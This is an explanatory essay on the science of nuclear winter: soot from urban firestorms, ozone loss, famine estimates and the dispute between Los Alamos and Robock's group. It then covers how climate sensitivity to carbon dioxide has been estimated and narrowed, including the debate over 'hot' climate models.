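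A war's location may matter as much as its size. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, compared an India–Pakistan war that released 5 Tg of soot with a United States–Russia war that released 16 Tg, and also included organic smoke. The smaller war destroyed about 12% of the world's ozone. This loss was greater than that from the larger war according to the paper's title, but comparable according to its text. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports Zhuo's explanation that air rises more strongly over the tropics and carries the smoke higher, so the smoke lasts longer and spreads further.

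Estimates of ozone loss from the same 5 Tg of soot still differ by more than a factor of three. Zhuo's 12% is about half the figure from Mills and colleagues, who left out the poorly understood reactions on the surface of soot particles. Newer simulations that include these reactions, along with chlorine and bromine from burning cities, give a loss of about 40% in the first year. Yook, Solomon and Stone (2026), in *Transient Responses of Northern Hemisphere Wintertime Circulation to Stratospheric Soot Injection*, also report an ozone hole over the Arctic. Chemists could narrow the range of estimates by measuring the reactions on soot in a laboratory.

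### From lost sunlight to famine

In the SCOPE study of the mid-1980s, researchers assumed that the world would grow no food for one year after a large war, and concluded that most people would starve. The 2007 results implied that harvests would fail for many years. For the India–Pakistan war, Mills and colleagues found that frost would shorten the growing season by 10 to 40 days a year for five years. A crop that needs the full season would then die before it ripened, even if the average temperature fell by only a degree or two.

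Researchers later put such results into models of crop growth. In the best-known study, published in *Nature Food* in 2022, Xia and colleagues combined crop and fishery models for six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, and calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

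The figure of 2 billion comes from scenarios of much larger India–Pakistan wars with more powerful weapons, which released 37 to 47 Tg of soot, not from the war with 100 small bombs. For 5 Tg, the study found that about 255 million people would be without food. Le Page cites a 2007 estimate of a billion deaths from an India–Pakistan war.

These death tolls depend heavily on what people do. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food and would already have eaten their stores. They considered feeding people some of the grain that now goes to livestock, and wasting less food, but not switching to hardier crops, greenhouses or unusual foods such as seaweed. More trade and adaptation would save lives. But they also assumed that each survivor would get just enough food to live on and everyone else would get none. No government has ever attempted such efficient rationing on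 that scale. If some people ate more than the minimum, more people would starve.

The assumption about trade is pessimistic but has some basis. Mills and colleagues point out that in 2008 India, Vietnam and other countries restricted food exports during a modest rise in prices, which caused severe shortages in the Philippines, Africa and Latin America. In a 2020 study of the 5 Tg war in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Jägermeyr and colleagues assumed instead that trade would continue. They found that trade and existing stores could make up for most of the lost harvest in the first year, but that by the fifth year the supply of maize and wheat would have fallen by more than 20% in 71 countries, home to 1.3 billion people.

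## How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

The climate simulations of the India–Pakistan war started with 5 Tg of soot already several kilometres up. Whether a war could put it there depends on the fires, and researchers disagree much more about the fires than about the climate. The amount of soot is a product, which this version splits more finely than the one given earlier:

soot in the stratosphere = weapons × area burned per weapon × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned × share that escapes rain × share that gets high enough

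For one small bomb on a South Asian city, the values might be

13 km² × 240 kg/m² × 100% × 2% × 80% × 100% ≈ 0.05 Tg

A hundred such bombs give 5 Tg of soot. The fuel load and the soot share are illustrative values that match this total. Halving any three of the factors would cut it to an eighth, or about 0.6 Tg, and none of the three changes would look unreasonable alone. In ModelE, 1 Tg caused about a fifth as much cooling as 5 Tg, so 0.6 Tg would probably cool the Earth by less than 0.2 °C.

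Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent, which they aren't. More fuel makes more soot and a hotter fire that sends the soot higher, and a fire with a very large amount of fuel may run short of oxygen.

### Where the numbers come from

The 13 square kilometres from Hiroshima correspond to a circle with a 2 km radius. Nagasaki had no firestorm, probably because of its uneven terrain (Hess 2020, *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*). Using Hiroshima as the model for every target therefore assumes the worse of the only two cases.

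Toon's group estimated the fuel by multiplying the number of people in the target area by an amount of flammable material per person, which they took from data on richer countries and halved for India and Pakistan. This gave 126 to 945 kg per square metre for the top 50 targets, compared with 100 for city centres in the TTAPS baseline. The top of the range is equivalent to a layer of solid wood about a metre and a half thick over the whole area, including streets, which is hard to believe for a city built largely of concrete. The estimate matters because Robock and colleagues gave high fuel loads in modern cities as one of two reasons why their simulated climate effects were so large and lasted so long.

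Researchers disagree even about how much wood there was to burn in Hamburg, where Allied bombing caused a firestorm in 1943. Toon's group estimated 120 to 470 kg per square metre, depending on how densely built the block was. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) reports that Penner's 1986 simulation of the same fire used about 26 kg per square metre. Averaging over streets and open ground may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

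Better surveys of urban fuel loads are possible. The conference abstract *Urban Fuel Loads in Potential Nuclear Targets* (2019) offers a procedure that later studies could extend with three-dimensional map data. Toon's abstract for CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026) mentions new satellite measurements of building types and volumes worldwide.

The share of fuel that becomes soot is also poorly known. Hess calls for experiments on whether modern building materials burn at all, and a way to scale results from small samples to whole cities.

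For the last two factors, Mills and colleagues assumed that rain would remove 20% of the soot at the start and placed the rest between about 9 and 13.5 km. They took these heights from Penner's Hamburg simulation and from a 2001 forest fire at Chisholm in Alberta. But the stratosphere starts at about 11 km over Hamburg and at 16 to 19 km over India and Pakistan, so their soot began in the troposphere and sunlight had to lift it into the stratosphere. Fires therefore only need to lift soot high enough for sunlight to raise it the rest of the way. Redfern and colleagues cite a climate simulation in which smoke released 3.5 to 7 km below the stratosphere eventually reached it.

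### The Los Alamos simulation

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) replaced many of these assumptions with a simulation of the explosion, the fire and the rising smoke. They used the same war scenario and climate model as Mills and colleagues.

The Los Alamos team simulated a generic suburb of Atlanta, for which it had data on buildings and vegetation, rather than an Indian or Pakistani city. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, and Hess explains that the team was reluctant to choose a foreign city as a target. The simulated bomb started fires at 400,000 points, which merged into one mass fire in dry, stable air.

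The team meant this to be a worst case. It assumed that the buildings would stay standing, because collapsed buildings smother the fire in the centre and leave only a ring of flames. It also assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel would become soot.

The 100 fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot. The cloud from the explosion rose to about 13 km, as expected for a bomb of this size, but carried little soot. Most of the soot stayed below 9 km, where rain removed 78% of it within two months. The surface cooled much less than in earlier studies, and mainly in the far north. The effect on global temperature was statistically detectable only in the first five years.

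Reisner's team also ran the climate model with 5 Tg of soot at 9 to 13 km and found climate effects similar to those in the earlier studies. This is probably the most useful run in the dispute. It shows that the two groups would agree about the climate if they agreed about the soot, and that their results differed mainly because of the soot's height.

The two soot totals, 3.7 and 5 Tg, are close only by coincidence. Toon's group assumed a lot of fuel, with a small share of it becoming soot, while the Los Alamos team assumed little fuel but that all the burned carbon became soot. Citing measurements of burning vegetation, the Los Alamos team later said this last assumption had overestimated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. Dividing 3.7 Tg by those factors leaves between 0.04 and 0.4 Tg, so the groups also disagree about the amount of soot by more than a factor of ten.

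### Robock's objections and the reply

Robock, Toon and Bardeen published a critical comment in 2019, objecting mainly to the amount of fuel. They identified the suburb as the area around the East Lake country club, and calculated that it had only 1.4 kg of fuel per square metre in the 13 square kilometres around the target and 9.1 kg per square metre across the whole simulated area. By a rule of thumb from the fires of the Second World War, a firestorm needs at least 40 kg per square metre. It also needs winds below 3.6 metres per second, an area of more than about 1.3 square kilometres, and half the buildings in that area on fire at once.

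*Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (Reisner, Koo and colleagues, 2019) reports new simulations by the Los Alamos team with more fuel. With 40 kg per square metre, the fire made about twice as much soot as before. With 720 kg, it made only about six times as much, because it used up oxygen faster than fresh air could replace it. Six times 3.7 Tg is about 22 Tg, and dividing by 10 to 100 gives 0.2 to 2 Tg. By this reckoning, even cities packed with fuel would produce well under 5 Tg of soot, before any loss to rain.

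The reliability of this result depends on how long the fire burns. Robock's group objected that the original simulation covered only 40 minutes, whereas the fires in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for many hours. The Los Alamos team answered that paper and other fine fuels burn first and supply most of the soot that can rise far, while furniture and other thick fuels smoulder later and send little soot up. That is plausible for a concrete city but less convincing for a firestorm, which keeps drawing in fresh air. In a separate study of fires with only 13 kg of fuel per square metre, Redfern and colleagues found that oxygen would have run too low for burning within half an hour if winds of up to 15 metres per second had not replaced it. This doesn't settle what would happen with 720 kg per square metre.

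Robock's group also thought the simulated winds were too strong for a firestorm. The reply gives a surface wind of 2.4 metres per second, which is below the limit and seems to answer the objection.

In its reply, the Los Alamos team also conceded to the critics that its simulated fire was not a firestorm, although the team had called it one in the abstract of its 2018 paper. The team now argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, because concrete burns poorly and collapses into rubble that smothers flames. In a 2019 seminar, Reisner added that recent simulations of a 100-kiloton explosion over Los Angeles or Chicago had not produced a firestorm either.

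These results would be more convincing if the model had first reproduced a real firestorm. Robock's group had asked for evidence that it could. A simulation of Hiroshima or Hamburg would provide that evidence, and would also help show which estimate of Hamburg's fuel is more accurate.

According to the 2018 abstract, significant global cooling from such a war is "highly unlikely". A single suburb with too little fuel for a firestorm isn't enough evidence for such a general claim. According to the more careful reply, researchers must fill critical gaps before anyone can meaningfully assess the probability of a global nuclear winter.

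### How much fuel has to burn?

Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, simulated the same 100-bomb war with their own models in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They used a weather model to calculate how high the smoke would rise, then put the soot into a climate model. When 10 kg of fuel burned per square metre, the soot soon dropped out of the troposphere and had no effect on average global climate. When 160 kg burned per square metre, in 100 simultaneous fires similar to the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled.

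The Livermore result therefore resembles the Los Alamos one for a suburb and the Robock group's for a dense city. The 160 kg is near the bottom of the range that Toon's group estimated for India and Pakistan. However, it counts only the fuel that burns, not all the fuel present. The Los Alamos team argues that most of the fuel in a concrete city would burn slowly or not at all, and the Livermore study doesn't test that claim.

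| Fuel (kg per m²) | Source of the figure | What the simulated fire did |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 near the target, 9.1 overall | Los Alamos suburb, as Robock's group calculated it | Most soot stayed below 9 km |
| 10 (burned) | Wagman and colleagues | No effect on average global climate |
| 13 | Redfern and colleagues | No firestorm, and height depended on the weather |
| 40 | Los Alamos, second study | Twice as much soot as in the first study |
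| 160 (burned) | Wagman and colleagues | Soot reached the stratosphere |
| 720 | Los Alamos, second study | Six times as much soot as in the first study |

In the Livermore simulation, the soot affected the planet's energy balance for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies. One likely reason is how the simulation treated the particles. Wagman and colleagues found that the cooling depended strongly on the smoke's composition and how the model represents particles, and Coupe's simulations had shown that soot falls out sooner when its particles clump together. Soot that starts lower also tends to disappear sooner. When Reisner's team used its own soot heights, the soot that remained aloft had an e-folding time of 4.2 years, compared with 8.4 years with the heights from Mills and colleagues.

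### Why the plume needs water

The most consequential of Robock's objections may be that the Los Alamos air was dry. A simple calculation shows why humidity matters. Rising air cools by about 10 °C per kilometre, while the air around it is only about 6 °C colder for each kilometre of height. A plume therefore loses about 4 °C of its advantage with every kilometre it climbs. To keep rising from 1 km to 15 km, roughly the height of the tropical stratosphere, it must start out warmer than its surroundings by

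14 km × 4 °C/km = 56 °C

or about 60 °C in round numbers. That assumes the plume mixes with no outside air. A fire with a radius of 1 km makes a narrow plume that mixes a great deal, and its plume would have to start about 300 °C warmer.

Firestorm plumes are much cooler than that by the time they reach 1 km. In simulations from 2022, they were typically 20 to 30 °C warmer than the surrounding air. A larger fire doesn't make the plume hot enough, because although the plume mixes less as it rises, it starts out less warm near the ground. Even an extremely intense fire with a radius of 10 km produced a plume only about 32 °C warmer than the surrounding air, roughly half the difference needed.

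Water can supply the rest. When vapour condenses into cloud droplets it releases heat, and one gram of vapour warms a kilogram of air by about 2.5 °C. Humid tropical air near the ground holds around 15 grams per kilogram, so condensing all of it would add

15 × 2.5 °C ≈ 37 °C

Adding the fire's 25 °C to that gives about 62 °C, which is just enough. The sum is rough because it ignores mixing, but ordinary thunderstorms reach the same heights on the heat from condensation, with almost no extra warmth at the ground.

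The 2022 simulations also tested the effect in a close copy of the Los Alamos atmosphere, where the stratosphere starts at 12 km. In dry air the soot collected at about 5 km, but at 70% relative humidity the same fire sent it up to 12 km. The plume reached the edge of the stratosphere whenever humidity was above about 50%, and behaved like a dry one only at 20% or less. When the Livermore team switched off the heat of condensation in its own model, the soot collected at 8 km instead of about 15 km.

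This is strong evidence that the dry simulation underestimated how high soot would rise in most weather. The Los Alamos team had already agreed that the question needed more research, but it had also noted that clouds produce rain, which might remove more than the 20% of soot that Mills and colleagues assumed. The 2022 simulations show that a firestorm can lift air to the stratosphere, but not how much soot would remain in it, because the simulated soot could not seed droplets or wash out with the rain.

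Redfern and colleagues had varied the weather in a different model. They simulated fires of two sizes in a uniform bed of logging debris, the densest fuel the model offered, and measured where the smoke was after 90 minutes. The smaller fire matches Hiroshima's, and the larger one represents a 100-kiloton weapon. The wind was 2.5 metres per second except where the table gives another speed.

| Weather | Smoke above 9 km, 2 km radius | Smoke above 12 km, 2 km radius | Smoke above 9 km, 4 km radius | Smoke above 12 km, 4 km radius |
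|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wind 0.5 m/s | 15% | 1.3% | 6% | 1.0% |
| Dry | 9% | 0.2% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Dry, wind 7.5 m/s | 0.01% | 0% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 25% humidity | 7% | 0.1% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 50% humidity | 15% | 1.0% | 15% | 1.8% |
| 75% humidity | 31% | 6.9% | 20% | 2.6% |

Moisture had the largest effect. The smaller fire lifted slightly less smoke at 25% humidity than in dry air. In the humid case, rain formed and sinking air carried smoke down. Strong wind almost stopped the smaller fire's smoke from rising.

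None of these fires became a firestorm. The debris in the area the bomb ignited burned out within four to seven minutes, leaving a ring of weaker fire at the edge, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much smoke from a burning city would rise that high. They are better evidence of how much the weather matters. With the same fuel and bomb, the share of smoke above 9 km ranged from almost nothing to nearly a third. A war would hit many cities in different weather, which would average out some of this variation, but the share could still differ greatly between South Asia's dry season and its monsoon.

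### Do the findings divide by institution?

In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the historian Ross (2025) argues that scientists' conclusions differ according to who employs them. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that a nuclear war would probably disrupt the climate severely, while those at the weapons laboratories have said it probably would not. Ross connects this to Sagan's argument that a first strike would also ruin the attacker. If Sagan was right, the threat of a first strike is less credible, and the laboratories benefit from a policy that depends on such threats.

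This has some merit. The laboratories have far more money and computing power than the university groups, and Ross reports that the two do not work together. Ross also quotes Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos scientist, who turned to national security while answering a technical question from the National Academies committee and urged scientists to be "very even handed". Ross points out that being even-handed does not mean preferring the milder estimate.

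However, the record fits the pattern less well than Ross suggests. The only recent laboratory study Ross cites is the Los Alamos paper of 2018. He does not cite the Livermore study, which found that soot from 100 small bombs could reach the stratosphere and cool the surface. In 1985, a Los Alamos model showed smoke lifting itself and lasting for months, which made the outlook worse. The best-known downward revision of the 1980s, the "nuclear autumn" article, came from Thompson and Schneider at a civilian research centre, and two of the harshest critics, Emanuel and Rathjens, worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

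People on both sides also had political motives, as Ross accepts. Sagan, for example, openly wanted deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. If an interest in the outcome were enough to discredit a result, it would discredit nearly all the work in the field and give no reason to prefer an estimate of 126 kg of fuel per square metre to one of 9 kg.

One scientist's digression at a meeting is thin evidence for Ross's further claim that a first-strike posture seems to be an abiding objective of the laboratories' scientists. But an institution can influence results without anyone intending it. Los Alamos did not want to name a foreign target, so its team simulated an American suburb, which had too little fuel for a firestorm. Robock's group found that problem by checking the fuel load, as anyone could have.

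### What the National Academies concluded

The 2025 National Academies review began with a classified phase that examined computer models of the source term. The published report covers each step from the weapons to their effects on society, except for radioactive fallout. The committee ran no models of its own and did not link its four example wars to particular climate outcomes.

The committee assumed that countries would use about half of their weapons and keep the rest in reserve. Its largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, whereas the 1985 National Research Council study considered a war with about 25,000.

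Applying the illustrative 0.05 Tg per weapon to these wars shows where the dispute matters most:

| Warheads | Soot at 0.05 Tg each | With three factors halved |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 Tg | 12.5 Tg |
| 400 | 20 Tg | 2.5 Tg |
| 150 | 7.5 Tg | 0.9 Tg |
| 1 | 0.05 Tg | 0.006 Tg |

These totals are not forecasts. Many warheads would hit missile silos and bases with little to burn, which would lower the totals, but most modern warheads are more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, which would raise them. Even after the three halvings, the largest war puts more than twice as much soot into the stratosphere as the 5 Tg that cooled the planet by over 1 °C in the 2007 simulation. For the regional war with 150 warheads, the same halvings reduce the cooling from serious to very little. If the Los Alamos team is right about how little soot such fires make and how low it stays, the totals for all four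 wars would be smaller still.

Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that committee members took a similar view at the public launch. They expected only the larger wars to put particles into the stratosphere with global effects, and said that the outcome of smaller wars would depend on the context. The committee had done no modelling, so they were judging other people's results. Reisner had estimated in 2019 that a significant effect on climate would require attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in one region.

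According to Ross, the studies the committee reviewed largely agreed that a large amount of smoke high in the atmosphere would cause substantial global cooling, but differed on whether that much would get there. The committee mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible.

The National Academies report leaves most of the source term unresolved. It calls the removal of particles by rain a major unknown and says that existing models often cannot adequately predict how high smoke from intense urban fires would rise. It adds that old city fires may be a poor guide, because building materials and safety standards have changed, and that nobody knows how much firefighters could do after a nuclear attack. The committee asked for better maps of urban fuel, measurements of smoke from urban and suburban fires, and climate simulations that try a range of smoke heights instead of assuming one.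 It also wanted modelling groups to run the same cases and compare their results.

A United Nations scientific panel is now reviewing the same evidence and should report in 2027. Ross describes it as the first UN study of its kind since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the study, and the United States abstained. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) is meant to help governments use such assessments, with a focus on the Nordic countries. The collection of papers was published in November after a workshop in Stockholm.

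A panel or workshop cannot supply the missing measurements. Toon wrote in the abstract of his October 2026 lecture for CISAC that no US federal agency had set up a research programme to make them.

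## Which climate claims stayed fixed while the numbers moved?

The explanation of why the surface warms has changed little since the 1960s. The largest uncertainty about the physics is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and published estimates of it have run from about 1 °C to more than 10 °C. Instruments have tracked carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, so climate scientists know their main input much better than nuclear winter researchers, who still disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

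### The height from which heat escapes

Averaged over the globe, the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. A planet with no atmosphere would give off that much heat at 255 K, or −18 °C, but the Earth's surface averages about 288 K, or 15 °C. Held and Soden (2000), in *Water Vapor Feedback and Global Warming*, explain the difference by the height from which the heat escapes. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and clouds absorb most of the infrared radiation that leaves the ground and then radiate heat themselves. On average, the radiation that finally reaches space starts about 5 km up, where the air is at about 255 K. Rising and sinking air keeps the temperature gradient below that level close to 6.5 K per kilometre, so the surface is warmer by

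5 km × 6.5 K/km ≈ 33 K

Extra carbon dioxide makes the air more opaque to infrared, so the radiation that escapes to space comes from higher up. Doubling the gas raises the average height it escapes from by about 150 metres. The air there is about 1 K colder, so it gives off about 4 watts per square metre less. The Earth then gains more energy than it loses, and it warms until the new level reaches 255 K. If the temperature gradient below stays the same, the ground also warms by about 1 K.

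Venus supports this explanation. Its clouds reflect so much sunlight that the planet absorbs less than Earth does, and without an atmosphere its surface would be at about 230 K. Its actual surface temperature is 737 K. Nelson (2023), in *Effects of Greenhouse Gases on Earth, Venus, and Mars*, points out that Venus's atmosphere is 96% carbon dioxide and its surface pressure is 92 times Earth's, so heat can escape only from a great height.

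In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström objected that carbon dioxide already absorbed all the infrared it could, so adding more would change nothing. Scientists took about fifty years to find the error, according to *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021). Even where the air is completely opaque, more gas raises the level from which heat escapes. Carbon dioxide also absorbs more weakly at wavelengths further from the centre of its main band, so extra gas widens the opaque band.

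The widening gives a rough way to calculate the forcing. In the simple model in *Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming* (2024), absorption falls to about 37% for every 12.5 units away from the centre of the band (the unit is waves per centimetre). Doubling the gas therefore moves each edge of the band outward by

12.5 × ln 2 ≈ 8.7 units

or about 17 units for both edges. In each of these units, the Earth now loses about 0.14 watts per square metre from the cold stratosphere, where before it lost about 0.41 from the warm surface. The total is

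17 × (0.41 − 0.14) ≈ 4.6 watts per square metre

Clouds and water vapour lower this figure because they already reduce the heat escaping at those wavelengths. Forster and colleagues' best estimate is 3.93. Every doubling of carbon dioxide widens the band by the same amount, so going from 280 to 560 parts per million has about the same effect as going from 560 to 1,120.

### From watts to degrees

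The eventual warming depends on how much more heat the Earth loses to space for each degree it warms:

warming = forcing ÷ extra heat lost per degree

If nothing but temperature changed, the Earth would lose about 3.2 watts per square metre more for each degree. But warming causes other changes, called feedbacks, that add to it or reduce it. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, about 6% more per degree in the warmest parts of the lower atmosphere and 15% more in the coldest, and the vapour traps heat. Melting snow and ice uncover darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Together the feedbacks lower the extra heat loss, and the warming rises:

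3.93 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 1.2 °C with no feedbacks
3.93 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.0 °C with feedbacks that match the IPCC's best estimate
3.93 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 4.9 °C with stronger feedbacks

The last two cases differ by only half a watt. A half-watt change in the other direction, from 1.3 to 1.8, lowers the warming by just 0.8 °C. Because the formula divides by a small number, modest errors in the feedbacks make high warming much harder to rule out than low warming.

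Forster and colleagues also estimated each feedback separately. The central values add up to a heat loss of 1.16 watts per degree, which gives a warming of 3.4 °C. In the table, each input varies across its 90% range while the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Range | Resulting climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing from doubled carbon dioxide | 3.46 to 4.40 W/m² | 3.0–3.8 °C |
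| Heat loss without feedbacks | 3.0 to 3.4 W/m² per °C | 2.9–4.2 °C |
| Water vapour and temperature gradient | 1.1 to 1.5 W/m² per °C | 2.9–4.1 °C |
| Snow and ice | 0.10 to 0.60 W/m² per °C | 2.8–4.3 °C |
| Vegetation, natural gases and dust | −0.27 to 0.25 W/m² per °C | 2.8–4.4 °C |
| Clouds | −0.10 to 0.94 W/m² per °C | 2.3–6.1 °C |

Clouds spread the result over almost 4 °C, more than twice the spread from any other input. They also cause about 70% of the differences in sensitivity between climate models. Low clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, while high clouds trap heat, and warming changes both. The low clouds over the subtropical oceans matter most. They are much smaller than the boxes a global model divides the air into, so modellers have to represent them with simplified formulas.

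### Forty years of nearly the same range

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate in 1896. He worked out by hand how much infrared the air would absorb at each latitude and included the extra water vapour. His answer, 5 to 6 °C, relied on crude measurements of absorption.

Fritz Möller had better measurements to work with in 1963, but his estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide was implausibly large. He balanced the energy budget at the ground and left out the extra heat that a warmer surface loses through evaporation and rising air. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald avoided this mistake in 1967 by balancing the budget for the whole column of air, using a one-dimensional model of the kind TTAPS would later use. In their model, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 2.4 °C, compared with 1.3 °C when they held water vapour fixed.

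In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences under the meteorologist Jule Charney compared early three-dimensional models from two groups and estimated climate sensitivity at about 3 °C, with a probable error of 1.5 °C either way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, still gave the same range in 2013. The range narrowed only when Sherwood and colleagues (2020) combined several kinds of evidence in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. Forster and colleagues did much the same for the IPCC's 2021 report.

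| Year | Source | Main method | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius | Calculation by hand | 5–6 °C |
| 1967 | Manabe and Wetherald | One-dimensional model | About 2.4 °C |
| 1979 | Charney's committee | Two groups' three-dimensional models, and judgement | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 1990–2001 | IPCC, first three reports | Climate models | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 2007 | IPCC | Models, recent warming and past climates | 2–4.5 °C |
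| 2013 | IPCC | The same, with longer records | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 2020 | Sherwood and colleagues | Combined evidence | 2.6–4.1 °C |
| 2021 | IPCC | Combined evidence | 2.5–4 °C |

From 2007 onward, these are "likely" ranges, which have about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value. The IPCC's 90% range in 2021 was 2 to 5 °C.

One reason for the long standstill was that scientists relied mainly on models, which did not come to agree about clouds as they improved. The temperature record was little help either, as a simple sum shows. Part of the forcing has not yet caused any warming, because the oceans are still taking up heat, so the energy imbalance has to come off the forcing first:

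sensitivity = 3.93 × warming so far ÷ (forcing so far − energy imbalance)

A warming of 1.3 °C, a forcing of 2.72 watts per square metre and an imbalance of 0.79 give a climate sensitivity of about 2.6 °C. But the forcing could be anywhere from 1.96 to 3.48, mainly because nobody knows exactly how much sunlight is reflected by aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, and by the clouds they brighten. The lower forcing gives a sensitivity of 4.4 °C and the higher one 1.9 °C.

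Past climates are better at limiting the upper end. At the coldest point of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the Earth was roughly 6 °C colder than before industrialisation. Larger ice sheets, more dust and less greenhouse gas had lowered the forcing by roughly 8 watts per square metre. If the response is proportional, doubled carbon dioxide would cause a warming of

6 × 3.93 ÷ 8 ≈ 2.9 °C

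A sensitivity of 5 °C would have made the ice age about 10 °C colder, well outside what the geological evidence supports. The estimate is uncertain because feedbacks may work differently in a cold world.

| Evidence | Central value | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of each feedback | 3.4 °C | 90% range of 2.1–7.7 °C |
| Warming since the nineteenth century | 2.5–3.5 °C | Very likely above 1.8 °C |
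| Past climates | 3.3–3.4 °C | Very likely above 1.5 °C, likely below 4.5 °C |
| Relations across models between sensitivity and something observable | 2.4–3.3 °C | 90% range of 1.5–5 °C |

None of these kinds of evidence is precise alone, but their errors differ. Suppose two independent kinds each leave a 10% chance that climate sensitivity is below 2 °C. For someone who starts out thinking that values above and below 2 °C are equally likely, the combined odds are 1/9 × 1/9, or 1 to 81, which is about a 1% chance. The real gain is smaller because the kinds of evidence overlap, and several use the same models.

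One step in the narrowing deserves suspicion because it could be an excuse for ignoring low estimates. Estimates from the recent temperature record had often come out low, and Forster and colleagues argued that the record is misleading because the eastern Pacific had warmed little, and cool water there helps to keep bright low clouds in place. They expect this "pattern effect" to fade, after which the same forcing will cause more warming. Scientists can test this explanation. If it is right, models should match satellite measurements better when modellers feed in the observed sea temperatures, and Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that they generally do. However, the models fail to produce the observed Pacific pattern on their own.

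### The models that ran too hot

A new generation of models widened the range of estimates for climate sensitivity just as the other evidence was narrowing it. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 18% of the models released around 2019 and 2020 had a sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation.

The higher sensitivity came partly from an improvement in how models represent clouds. Earlier models put too little liquid water and too much ice in the clouds over the Southern Ocean. As the air warms, ice in clouds gives way to droplets, which reflect more sunlight and so reduce the warming. Clouds that are already mostly liquid have less ice to lose, so this effect is weaker. When several groups corrected the clouds, their models became more sensitive.

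Forster and colleagues compared the models with observations. Most of the very sensitive models simulated too much warming since the 1970s, and the few that researchers had used to simulate the ice age and two ancient warm periods did not match the estimated temperatures. Partly for this reason, the IPCC for the first time did not treat the models' own sensitivities as evidence. The other kinds of evidence also already used models, so including these sensitivities would have counted the same information twice. For its temperature projections, the IPCC gave more weight to models that matched past warming and combined them with a simple model set to the new range. Depending on emissions, this lowered the projected warming in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7 °C compared with a plain average of the models.

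In *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues urged other researchers to follow the IPCC and not average all climate models equally, which they worried would exaggerate the damage in studies of heatwaves, crops and disease. Their simplest remedy is to leave out every model whose transient climate response falls outside the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C. This response is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. The remaining models give about the same global warming as the IPCC's projections, but the method discards 40% of the models.

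The main argument against this is that a model that gets the world's average temperature wrong can still be right about a particular region. *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, 2022), a letter to *Nature*, opposed the proposal, and WMO's *Impact studies should include high-sensitivity climate models* (2024) describes a later study that makes the regional argument. Hausfather's group had already conceded part of the point, for example that future drought in the south-west of North America hardly depends on a model's sensitivity. The title of Kornhuber et al. (2024), *Global emergence of regional heatwave hotspots outpaces climate model simulations*, indicates that heatwaves in some regions have also worsened faster than models simulated. Hausfather's group also wanted to keep the hot models for studying unlikely but severe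 outcomes, and suggested comparing all models at the same level of warming, such as 2 °C, regardless of when they reach it.

For global temperature, the decision to give the hot models less weight looks sound, because the IPCC tested them against observations. Models with a sensitivity below 2 °C also fitted past climates poorly. But one of the tests, against the warming since the 1970s, was imperfect. Forster and colleagues thought natural variability had probably made sensitivity estimates from those decades too low.

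### What the energy imbalance adds

Newer studies compare models with the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it loses. The imbalance averaged 0.50 watts per square metre from 1971 to 2006 and 0.79 from 2006 to 2018. Its ten-year average reached a record high in 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *How a record high energy imbalance is driving global warming* (2026).

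Myhre and colleagues separated the satellite record for 2001 to 2023 into sunlight and infrared. A warmer surface gives off more infrared, which narrows Earth's energy imbalance, while shrinking ice and changing clouds let the Earth absorb more sunlight, which widens it. The satellites show strong trends in both. Models with a climate sensitivity below 2.5 °C show only weak trends, and every model at or below 2.93 °C falls outside the measured range. A sensitivity of 2.5 °C would fit the sunlight trend only if the models underestimate the recent effect of cleaner air by at least half. The net trend showed no clear relation to sensitivity.

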